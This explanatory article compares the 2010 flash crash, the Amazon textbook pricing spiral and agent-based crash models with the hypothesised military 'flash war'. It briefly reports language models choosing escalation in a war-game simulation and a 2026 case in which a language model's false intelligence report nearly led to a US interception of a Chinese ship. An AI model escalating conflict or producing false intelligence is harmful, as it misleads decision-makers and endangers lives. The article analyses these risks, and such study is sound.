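# Flash crashes as a model for interacting military automation

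## The comparison between flash crashes and a "flash war"

A flash crash is a sudden, deep fall in market prices followed by a quick and at least partial recovery. The best-known example occurred in US markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive prices to extremes. Since the mid-2010s, writers on military AI have cited such crashes as a warning of a hypothetical "flash war", in which opposing automated weapons, defences or cyber systems react to one another so fast that violence escalates before people can step in.

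Flash crashes have happened, and investigators have the trading records, but a flash war is a forecast. How far the crashes can support that forecast depends on how markets work, so a few basic terms come first.

### How a market matches orders

Most large exchanges run on a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The exchange's computer matches each incoming order against the best offers on the list. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

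| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at $9.99 | 100 shares at $10.01 |
| 200 shares at $9.98 | 200 shares at $10.02 |
| 100 shares at $9.90 | 100 shares at $10.10 |
| 100 shares at $9.50 | 100 shares at $10.50 |

Someone who wants to sell 300 shares immediately, at any price, sells 100 at $9.99 and 200 at $9.98, so the price falls by one cent. Liquidity is the amount people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and this market has a fair amount of it.

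Now suppose a single trader, a market maker, posted both 200-share offers. A market maker continually offers to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices, here four cents a share. If the market maker gets nervous and withdraws, the same sale of 300 shares goes through at $9.99, $9.90 and $9.50. An order that moved the price by one cent now moves it by 49 cents, or about 5%, though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

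High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. These programs react in large part to other programs' orders. To study the combined effect, researchers often build an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow individual rules and the overall outcome is not programmed in advance. A researcher might give each of a thousand simulated traders a rule such as "sell if the price has fallen 1% in the last minute", let them trade, and see whether a crash occurs.

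On 6 May 2010, leading US share indices fell and rebounded in under half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). US regulators traced the fall to one unusually fast automated sale and the reactions of high-frequency trading programs to it, but other researchers dispute this account.

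### The $23.7 million textbook

A smaller case from the following year is easier to analyze because it had only two participants. In April 2011 the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Eisen tracked the prices and found a pattern, which Adweek reprinted. Once a day "profnath" set its price at 0.9983 times that of "bordeebook", and some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

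If bordeebook's price starts the day at *P*, profnath moves to 0.9983*P*, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983*P*, or about 1.268*P*. Both prices rise by nearly 27% a day and double in just under three days. From a hypothetical starting price of $50, the price would pass $23 million in about 55 days. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) recounts that the real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and intervened.

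Neither rule looks absurd alone. Slightly undercutting a competitor is ordinary, and if both sellers had done it, the price would have fallen gradually. It spiralled upwards because of how the two rules interacted, which neither seller had designed. Journalists immediately likened the episode to the previous year's crash, as in CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). But the textbook's price rose only once a day, and anyone who had looked at the listing could have stopped it. The case is good evidence that interacting algorithms can go wrong, but not that they do so too fast for people to intervene.

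### How the comparison reached military writing

An early use of "flash war" appears in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a Defense One essay by Velez-Green (2015), then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It was published the week governments met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Velez-Green told three stories: the textbook, the 2010 crash, and the night in September 1983 when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a computer warning of five incoming American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. The Petrov story fits poorly with the other two because it involved one faulty machine and no interaction between machines. It showed the value of a person who can refuse to believe the computer, which Velez-Green called a "human circuit breaker".

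The essay's main scenario was a cyber conflict. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's infrastructure, and A's defences automatically counterattack. As the volume of attacks grows, it crosses preset thresholds that widen the retaliation to new networks. Velez-Green added that people who notice the spiral early may still not stop it, because whichever side ceases fire first is left exposed to the other's attacks. Many later versions leave out this point.

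In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, explained the comparison using the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident". In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, failures may be rare, but with enough use they become close to inevitable. Scharre argued that war makes this worse because it adds an opponent. Competitors do not share their algorithms, so neither can foresee how the two will interact, and each can exploit an opposing algorithm that it can predict. Scharre reported the dispute over the flash crash's causes and concluded only that automated trading "at the very least played a role in exacerbating the crash". He also noted that war, unlike regulated markets, has no arbiter to call "time out", a difference that nearly everyone has repeated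 since.

A year later, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer moved the argument from the safety of single weapons to relations between states. They imagined two swarms of autonomous weapons close together during a severe crisis. Each side's software has a split second to react to signs of attack, and may have to use its weapons or lose them. Sun glint mistaken for a rocket flame, or a sudden move by the other swarm, could then start the shooting. To show that this was more than theory, Altmann and Sauer cited the textbook and the 2010 crash, as Velez-Green had. They added that the mechanism needs autonomous weapons on both sides, so it would not operate against an enemy who has none.

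One part of Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) is titled "Flash War". By then the phrase was also appearing in professional military writing. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three serving US officers, opened an article with an imaginary flash war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange. In their story, neither side has fielded fully autonomous weapons and human leaders authorise the strikes, so they use the term much more loosely than Altmann and Sauer, whose scenario involves swarms fighting each other.

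Scharre was more doubtful than the book's headings suggest. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a talk about the book, he called a flash war between physical weapons "probably not that plausible". He said robots might well start shooting at each other, but physics would limit them to speeds at which people could begin to react. He called cyberspace "entirely different" because interactions there could happen in milliseconds. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he discussed large-scale physical combat too fast for humans to control, which he thought might be several decades away. He worried about an arms race in speed, in which each side automates because it fears that the other will.

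The comparison has since become standard in writing on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, likens feedback loops between autonomous weapons to flash crashes and warns that conflict could escalate before humans can intervene. Repeating the comparison has added little evidence for it. Most retellings rely on the 2010 crash, a few also use the example of the textbook, and none of those described here cites a real exchange of fire that escalated in this way.

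### The argument step by step

These writers seldom separate the steps of their reasoning. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Fast algorithms that interact can produce outcomes that none of their designers intended.
2. Opposing military systems will interact in this way.
3. People will be too slow to stop them.
4. The brakes that markets have are missing in war.
5. So escalation that nobody chose is a real risk.

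Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and a good case for one does nothing for the next.

Claim (1), that interacting algorithms can surprise their designers, is the easiest to establish. Trading records and agent-based models are directly relevant, and the textbook alone is enough to show that it can happen. It is more useful to know how often it happens and under what conditions, which testing programs one at a time will not reveal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test today's AI systems in isolation, although errors that are tolerable in a single system can compound once many systems respond to one another.

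Whether opposing military systems will interact like this (2) depends on their equipment and orders: which systems can detect each other, what each may do without asking a person, and whether one side's response is the kind of event that triggers the other's. Scenarios can show what the premise would require, but not whether any military would build such systems. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, states write their "red lines" into drone fleets, one violation sets off a response that crosses a deeper line, and the cascade ends in global war. Direct evidence is hard to get. Altmann and Sauer think the two sides could never test these encounters beforehand, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article on how autonomy might affect US behaviour in crises, concedes that without historical data analysts risk "mistaking projections for data".

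Simulations fill part of the gap. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others in which language models, programs that generate text, ran eight imaginary nations. All five models showed some form of escalation, even though they had peaceful options. The experiment concerns what such models tend to choose, and has little to do with speed or with the fixed rules of a missile defence.

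The evidence for the claim that people will be too slow (3) is timing. The right measure, from Scharre's 2016 report, is the damage a system can do between when it starts to go wrong and when a person corrects it. Suppose that noticing a problem, understanding it and getting an order through takes five minutes. In that time, two programs that answer each other every hundredth of a second can complete 30,000 rounds. Two groups of drones that need twenty seconds per exchange can complete 15, which could still be disastrous, but a commander watching would see the fighting escalate. Scharre's distinction between cyberspace and physical combat therefore matters a great deal, and a single verdict on "military AI" is unlikely to be right.

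The absence of brakes (4) is partly a fact, since no authority oversees warring states as an exchange oversees its traders. But there may still be other brakes, and Scharre concluded that militaries would have to install their own fail-safes. The relevant evidence is therefore what limits each side has put on its own systems, what lines of communication exist between the two sides, and whether any of these would work in time. Velez-Green's point about stopping first is the main reason for pessimism, because a side that applies a brake alone may suffer badly for it.

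Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion (5) is only that the danger exists. It doesn't give a probability or compare the danger with that of people escalating by themselves, as they have always done. Hammond and colleagues warn of rapid unintended escalation, but they also note that sufficiently robust AI could help decision-makers avoid it by taking in more information and giving honest estimates of uncertainty.

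### Inadvertent, accidental and deliberate escalation

Escalation that nobody chose can be inadvertent or accidental. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that the actor did not expect to be escalatory. Scharre gave an example in his 2018 talk in which the United States programs an underwater robot to shoot at anything that tries to grab it, and a Chinese robot, also following its instructions, tries. The firefight would result from rules both navies chose, though neither intended it. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody ordered, such as a malfunction that launches a weapon. A flash war could mix the two, with a faulty first shot followed by a series of replies that all work exactly as programmed. Better engineering would help prevent the first shot but not the replies. Preventing those depends on each side knowing what the other's systems will treat as an attack.

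A near-clash in spring 2026 shows why these categories should be kept distinct. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran, an analyst used a language model to produce a US intelligence report that wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The US military made plans to intercept the ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, stresses that this happened under direct human supervision. Had the interception led to fighting, it would have been inadvertent escalation, a deliberate use of force based on a false belief. The episode is strong evidence that AI errors can push people towards force, but it doesn't support the idea of machines setting one another off, because no Chinese system was responding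 to an American one.

In a deliberate fast attack, someone chooses to escalate and uses automation to do it quickly. Altmann and Sauer treat this separately from unwanted escalation. Swarms may be cheap, they keep the attacker's soldiers out of harm's way, and they are hard to defend against. Together, these features give a state a reason to strike first. That danger would remain even if every system on both sides behaved exactly as its owner predicted.

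## Selling, inventories and the crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash is unusually well documented. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that autumn, and MarketWatch reprinted an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). In *The Flash Crash* (2011), Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues studied every trade in the futures market where the fall began. The same four economists published a revised and more cautious version under the same title (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). The regulators and the economists agree on most points, but their accounts are not independent, because the regulators drew on an early draft of the economists' paper.

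### A large order in a nervous market

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day, and all E-minis trade on a single electronic exchange. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to insure against a fall, since a gain on the futures offsets a loss on the shares.

By half past two, worries about Greek government debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm. The firm said it had not intended to disrupt the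 market.

The order was very large, but its speed was more unusual than its size. Within the previous year the same company had made a sale at least as large, using human traders and several algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May the company used one algorithm, with the sole instruction to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. It set no minimum price or duration, and the algorithm completed the sale in about 20 minutes.

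The rule seemed reasonable. A seller who keeps to a small share of the trading in a busy market should be able to avoid overwhelming buyers, provided that heavy trading means many people want to buy.

### The fall in the futures market

Sixteen high-frequency trading accounts did about a third of all E-mini trading. They were probably among the first buyers of the fund's contracts, but they did not want to keep them. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues examined, the sixteen together never held more than about 4,000 contracts in either direction. A larger group of slower market makers, with nearly 200 accounts, never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups had room for less than a tenth of the fund's order.

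The fast traders built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the fund for the same buyers, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the market, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly trading with one another, a pattern called hot-potato trading, in which fast traders repeatedly pass the same positions around without finding a lasting buyer. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, bringing the E-mini's loss since 2:32 to 6.4%. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and by 3:08 the price had nearly returned to where it began.

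Kyle (2014) gave totals for the 13 minutes of falling prices in the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. The table leaves out small traders, who barely mattered.

| Type of trader | Contracts bought | Contracts sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 153,804 | 152,436 | +1,368 |
| Slower market makers | 33,694 | 32,489 | +1,205 |
| Investors who were net buyers that day | 78,359 | 28,694 | +49,665 |
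| Investors who were net sellers that day | 10,502 | 94,101 | −83,599 |
| Others, including arbitrageurs | 221,236 | 189,790 | +31,446 |

Over the whole 13-minute fall, then, the high-frequency traders bought slightly more contracts than they sold. They bought contracts and sold them again at a bad moment, and their enormous volume of trading moved very few contracts to anyone who kept them.

### How the selling rule fed on its own volume

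That trading sped up the fund's selling because its algorithm set sales at 9% of market volume. During the fall, traders exchanged about 499,000 E-minis, compared with an average of 62,000 in the same minutes of the three previous days. At the ordinary pace, the fund would have sold about 430 contracts a minute and needed almost three hours to sell 75,000.

Much of the extra volume came from frightened traders and would have existed without the fund. But some of it was traders reselling the fund's own contracts to one another, and the algorithm responded to all of it by selling faster. Kyle concluded that this hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably deepened the temporary fall in price.

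An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can get out of hand. Let *V* be the total number of contracts traded per minute and *S* the number the fund sells, so that *S* = 0.09*V*. Suppose everyone else's business comes to *V*₀ = 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* times before somebody keeps it. Total volume is then *V* = *V*₀ + *kS*. Putting the two equations together gives

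*V* = 20,000 / (1 − 0.09*k*).

The real algorithm used the previous minute's volume, so the effect builds up over several minutes. The last column shows how long the fund would take to sell 75,000 contracts if it started from a volume of 20,000.

| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | 0.09*k* | Level towards which volume climbs | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 22,000 a minute | 38 minutes |
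| 5 | 0.45 | 36,400 a minute | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | 200,000 a minute | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | no ceiling | 8 minutes |

The loop gain, 0.09*k*, is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in each full round of reactions. If *k* = 5, 100 extra contracts of trading lead the algorithm to sell 9 more. These change hands five times, producing 45 extra contracts of trading, then about 20 in the next round, and so on until the effect dies away. Once *k* exceeds about 11, each round is bigger than the last, and volume keeps rising until the fund has nothing left to sell. Doubling *k* from 5 to 10 far more than doubles the total extra trading, so a market can seem stable when it is fairly close to this threshold.

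Nobody knows the real *k*, which must have changed from second to second, and the illustration ignores prices. The 14 seconds of hot-potato trading still give a sense of scale. Fast traders added about 200 contracts to their holdings while 27,000 contracts traded, and a 9% rule would require about 2,400 more sales in response to that volume. This could happen without any program malfunctioning, because the fund had tied its selling to trading volume, which its own selling increased.

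This loop does not fully explain the crash, because rapid selling pushed the price down only while buyers were scarce. When the exchange paused trading, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, and the price rose throughout.

### How the fall reached shares and funds

The price of the E-mini and the prices of the shares in the S&P 500 normally move together because arbitrageurs profit from any gap. When the E-mini is cheap relative to the shares, they buy it and sell the shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the index. On 6 May their purchases helped absorb the mutual fund's E-mini sales, but their own sales spread the selling pressure to the stock market. SPY fell by more than 6%.

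A separate problem then arose in the trading of individual shares. Many firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell shares had built in automatic pauses that gave people time to think when prices moved too far. At about 2:45 many of these pauses took effect at once, and the people in charge had to decide whether to go on trading. They later told regulators they had worried that the price data might be wrong, or that the exchanges might cancel some trades afterwards and leave a firm with a position it did not want. Some feared that a catastrophe had occurred that they had not yet heard about.

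Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to trading by hand but had to limit themselves to a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The firms that usually filled small investors' orders for brokers sent those orders to the exchanges instead, where there was hardly anyone to take them.

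In some shares the only quotes left were stub quotes, absurdly low or high prices that market makers post because the rules oblige them to quote something. Sellers who had set no minimum price traded at these quotes, and shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent. Other shares sold for up to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. But more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold for within 10% of their 2:40 price.

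### Withdrawal and hot-potato trading

The penny trades and the 27,000 contracts came from different processes, though they are often mentioned together. The penny trades came from a liquidity withdrawal, in which traders cancel or shrink their offers, as the nervous market maker did in the 300-share example. The 27,000 contracts came from hot-potato trading, in which traders stay and trade rapidly but hardly any of them end up holding more than before. A thin order book is a sign of withdrawal. Hot-potato trading is harder to spot because its high volume makes the market look healthy, and investors may believe they can sell safely.

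High-frequency traders did not all behave the same way, even during that one afternoon. Those in the E-mini showed the hot-potato pattern. Withdrawal was most obvious among the firms that supplied offers in individual shares, which included some high-frequency traders, though others kept trading.

In 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues thought that the slower E-mini market makers had not changed their strategies much while prices were falling, although about half of them closed their positions and left after the pause. In the 2017 version of their paper, they used a different statistical test and found that these traders' pattern of trading did change during the fall. The market makers also lost money because they bought as prices fell and held on to the contracts.

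One process can set off the other. As their usual trading partners left, the fast traders increasingly dealt with each other. Kyle conjectured that anonymity also contributed. Market makers on a physical trading floor could see who was offering them a deal and avoid each other. The E-mini exchange hides traders' identities, so a fast trader cannot tell when a buyer is another fast trader about to sell.

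### The dispute over blame

In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not trigger" the crash but made it worse. One reason they gave was that these traders rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, so they could not have caused or prevented the fall without behaving very differently from usual.

The high-frequency traders had also behaved much as usual. The economists measured how traders' holdings changed from one second to the next as prices moved, and compared the crash with the three previous days. They found no significant difference for high-frequency traders while prices were falling. This is useful evidence, but the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, which is little data for detecting a change. Prices and holdings also affect each other, and the economists state in the 2017 version that their basic comparison does not establish cause and effect.

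Unchanged behaviour can still be harmful. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on ordinary days high-frequency traders did about a third of the selling that took up other people's standing offers to buy, but 55% of it just before the price ticked down. They were good at taking the last offers at a price before it moved. In a deep market this costs slower traders a little money. In a market with almost no offers at lower prices, the same behaviour may help push the price down a long way. A program's record on calm days is a poor guide to this effect, because the market around the program changed on 6 May.

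Another explanation is that the crash was mainly due to the size of the sale. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva compared 2010 with four other episodes, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and argued that sales that look small relative to the whole market can be large enough to cause a crash. High-frequency trading did not exist in 1929, so a crash does not require it. But size alone does not seem to explain the 2010 crash. Using the same approach, Kyle estimated that a $4 billion sale should lower the price by about 2.5%, well short of the 6.4% fall, and suggested that the speed of the sale would have amplified its effect.

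Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) attributes the crash to broken links between markets. Traders can buy and sell the same US share on a dozen exchanges, and arbitrageurs connect them. If arbitrage stops, a seller on one exchange can reach only the buyers there. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explained that prices had drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares that showed this first were also the first to fall. At the worst point, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than SPY was selling for, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close at once. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that trading under these conditions cost the fund blamed for the crash between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

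This does not fit easily with the regulators' account, in which ordinary arbitrage spread the crash. Both could be true at different moments, with arbitrage carrying the fall into shares and then failing when prices moved too fast. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Madhavan (2012) offers some support in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, which found that the degree to which a security's trading was scattered across exchanges helped to explain extreme price moves. This finding applies to the shares and funds, however, and not to the E-mini, which traded on only one exchange.

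Even the fund's conduct is disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to accept them, which would make it harder to say that the fund pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of the kind that trade immediately at whatever price is available. US authorities later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing deceptive orders. Nearly a decade afterwards, Yueshen wrote that the true cause of the crash was still not understood.

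The evidence best supports the view that a large, hasty sale hit a market already short of buyers, and that fast traders made things worse for a few minutes, though how much worse is unknown. The finding about 16 accounts in one futures contract may not hold for fast traders in every flash crash, since those in the stock market behaved differently that same afternoon.

The regulators' account of the crash began with the fund's sale and gave a large role to the firms that stopped trading. Military writing often simplifies this account. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton write that the official investigation found high-frequency algorithms "were the primary drivers" of the crash, though they add that the definitive cause "remains elusive". They also write that the Dow fell by over 9% in five minutes, but that figure includes losses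 from earlier in the day.

The simpler version also makes the crash look more like a flash war than it was. The clearest example of programs reacting to each other too fast for anyone to step in is the 14 seconds before the pause, when the E-mini lost 1.7%. Before that, people at a fund had chosen to sell $4.1 billion of futures with no limit on price. Afterwards, people at trading firms could not tell from their screens what was going on and decided to stay out of the market.

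## How agent-based market models produce crashes

In an agent-based model, researchers can repeatedly simulate the crash of 6 May 2010 without the mutual fund's order, or with slower high-frequency traders, to see whether prices still collapse, which they can't do with the real market. Several groups have used such models to separate the conditions necessary for a crash from those that only make crashes deeper or more frequent.

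### How the simulations are built

The modeller first chooses the types of trader. A fundamental trader estimates what the asset is worth, then buys below that value and sells above it. A momentum trader buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. A noise trader buys or sells at random, which represents the reasons to trade that the model leaves out. Most models also include market makers, usually with a limit on how much they may hold. Many modellers use "zero-intelligence" traders, which do not learn, forecast or plan, so a crash in a market made up only of these traders cannot be the result of a clever strategy.

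The modeller then decides when each trader acts. A step of simulated time may last from 50 milliseconds to a minute. Some traders act at random intervals around an average, and others act only when the price has moved.

Most recent models of flash crashes match orders in a working limit order book, so the simulated trading sets prices. Older models of forced selling often calculated prices with a formula instead. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) listed twelve such models, all of which assumed that each extra unit sold lowers the price by about the same proportion. Such a formula cannot show a market becoming more fragile as offers disappear.

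Finally, the modeller takes some numbers from real data, adjusts others until the simulated prices look realistic, and guesses the rest. Simulated prices usually count as realistic if they share a few statistical regularities with real ones. For example, very large moves are more common than a bell curve would predict, and large moves tend to occur close together in time.

### Traders copied from 6 May 2010

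Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, simulated the futures market where the crash began. They used zero-intelligence traders in several classes, which differed in how fast they sent orders and where in the book they placed them. The classes came from Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the real trading records. Paulin and colleagues later rebuilt the model with some changes, using these settings:

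| Type of trader | Number | Average time between actions | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,500 | 2 hours | Places small random orders |
| Fundamental | 2,500 | 1 minute | Trades towards its own estimate of value; stops if the price moves over 70 ticks in a minute |
| Opportunistic | 1,600 | 2 minutes | Follows a random signal that stands for news |
| Market maker | 320 | 20 seconds | Offers to buy and sell; stops if the price moves over 24 ticks in a minute |
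| High-frequency | 16 | 0.35 seconds | Favours the side with more orders; sells off or buys back quickly at its holding limit |

A tick is the smallest step by which the price can change. The high-frequency traders choose between buying and selling with the probability

*P*(buy) = *Q*<sub>bid</sub> / (*Q*<sub>bid</sub> + *Q*<sub>ask</sub>),

where the two *Q*s are the quantities on offer at the best buying and selling prices. If buyers want 100 contracts and sellers offer 300, each high-frequency trader sells with a probability of 75%. All sixteen see the same book, so they lean the same way without communicating.

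To set off a crash, the modellers added a seller that, like the mutual fund's algorithm, limited its orders to a fixed share of the previous minute's volume. In one run of about 83 simulated minutes, offers to buy shrank after this seller started. Roughly half an hour later, they almost vanished and the price plunged. After the selling ended, fundamental traders bought and the price recovered.

Paulin and colleagues then varied the seller's share of volume and the time between its orders. They ran each of 77 combinations 100 times and counted any fall of over 5% within five minutes as a crash. Larger orders and shorter gaps both made crashes more likely, and for any gap, crashes almost never happened below a certain share. With the real fund's 9% share and an average of ten seconds between orders, the price crashed about two minutes after selling began. The result was very sensitive to both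 values. The 9% came from the regulators' account, but the modellers chose the ten seconds themselves.

In this model, prices don't crash without the determined seller and don't recover without the fundamental buyers. These runs varied only the seller, so they do not show how much the market makers' withdrawal or the high-frequency traders' selling contributed to the crash.

The 2012 version also had two flaws that Paulin and colleagues pointed out. It let each of the sixteen high-frequency traders hold up to 3,000 contracts, or 48,000 in total, although the regulators' figure of 3,000 was for all of them combined. It also kept every order within ten ticks of the best price, which ruled out stub quotes and made the crash too gradual. It still reproduced the rough shape of the real fall and recovery, so matching that shape is not a very demanding test.

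### Fast traders that act when prices move

Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014), in *Rock around the Clock*, produced crashes without adding a large seller. Their market has 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, and each run lasts 1,200 one-minute sessions. A slow trader acts every 10 to 40 minutes and follows either a momentum rule or a fundamental rule, usually whichever would have earned more recently:

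- momentum order = 0.04 × (latest price change) + random noise
- fundamental order = 0.04 × (estimated value − latest price) + random noise

Fast traders respond to price changes rather than the clock. Each trades only if the last price change exceeded its own threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 20%, and is equally likely to buy or sell. It sees the slow traders' orders before placing its own, scales its order to the volume waiting on the other side, and accepts a price up to 1% worse than the best available. In this model, "fast" therefore means acting after the slow traders within each minute, not reacting in milliseconds.

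The modellers defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Over 50 runs with both fast and slow traders, they counted an average of 8.8 crashes per run. Without the fast traders, they found no crashes, and prices were about a quarter as volatile.

Three conditions coincided in the simulated crashes: a wide gap between the best buying and selling prices, fast traders' orders that were nearly all to sell, and slow traders' orders that were mostly to buy. Fast traders choose at random whether to buy or sell, but they can all sell together because often very few of them are active. After a 1% price move, only about five of the hundred fast traders have a low enough threshold to trade, and all five will choose to sell one time in 32. After a 10% move, about fifty trade, and their choices nearly balance. A small move can therefore leave the market exposed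 to the random choices of a few fast traders, while a crash brings in many more, whose orders help the price recover.

The modellers also changed how long a fast trader's unfilled order stayed in the book before the trader cancelled it.

| Sessions before cancellation | Crashes per run | Average length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 |
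| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

When fast traders cancel orders quickly, they also trade aggressively, which uses up the slow traders' offers and widens the gap between buying and selling prices, so crashes become more frequent. But quick cancellation also removes orders at crash prices that would otherwise delay the recovery. A rule that discouraged cancellation might therefore make crashes less frequent but longer.

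This market crashes only when the fast traders are present, and order cancellation affects how often it crashes. It is less clear which of the fast traders' features matters. Taking them out removes their timing, thresholds, order sizes and pricing all at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of speed.

### Crashes that spread through borrowing

The 2010 crash spread from one futures contract to hundreds of shares and funds. To see whether borrowing alone could spread a crash, Paulin and colleagues simulated 50 assets, each with an order book and traders like those in their version of the E-mini model. The only links between the assets were 50 investment funds that had bought them partly with borrowed money.

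Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own and borrows $3 million, so that its leverage, the ratio of borrowed money to its own, is 3. If its $4 million of assets lose a fraction *x* of their value, its own money shrinks to 1 − 4*x* million while the debt stays the same. Its leverage becomes

3 / (1 − 4*x*).

In one of the main settings, the bank steps in once leverage is 1% above its starting level, which happens when *x* reaches only 0.25%. If the fund had divided its money equally among 25 assets, a fall of about 6% in one of them would be enough. The fund must then sell some of everything it owns until its leverage is back where it started. Its sales push down the other 24 prices, which hurts every fund that holds those assets.

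The modellers deliberately crashed one asset and ran the model five times for each of 210 combinations of leverage, fund size and the bank's tolerance for rises in leverage. They found a sharp boundary between combinations in which almost no funds failed and those in which nearly all did. More leverage and larger funds made the system less stable. When the bank tolerated a rise in leverage of more than 3%, crashes spread from asset to asset very slowly, if at all.

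Another 10,500 runs varied which funds owned which assets. When funds borrowed little, spreading their money across many assets protected them, and no wave of failures occurred once each fund invested in at least three-quarters of the assets. When they borrowed heavily, the same diversification gave the crash more ways to spread. At the lower levels of borrowing, well-diversified systems seldom failed, but when they did, the failures typically reached every fund.

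A crash can spread in this model only if funds have assets in common and must sell when prices fall. Leverage, fund size and the bank's tolerance determine whether it spreads and how fast. Paulin and colleagues call this forced selling a "sufficient" channel, which allows for other channels. The regulators' account of the 2010 flash crash relied heavily on arbitrage between futures and shares, which this model doesn't include.

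### Slow correction and weak anchors

Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018), economists at the Bank of England, tested the effect of speed more directly in *The deeds of speed*. They simulated a currency market with a fundamental trader, a momentum trader, a noise trader and two market makers. Each run covered a trading day of 27,000 one-second steps. The market makers offered less after sharp price moves, because these may mean that someone else has better information.

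The economists adjusted five settings in the model to match sterling-dollar prices from 3 to 7 October 2016. That week ended with a real flash episode. According to Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), sterling fell nearly 10% in about 40 seconds and regained most of the loss within ten minutes.

When all five traders acted about equally often, prices were stable, even though the momentum trader sold as prices fell and the market makers pulled back. Crashes appeared when the momentum trader and one market maker traded much more often than the others, and they became more frequent as the difference in speed grew. A large initial price move was not enough by itself to cause a crash. The fundamental trader was willing to buy at the low price but acted too late, so trading halts helped in these simulations by giving it time to buy.

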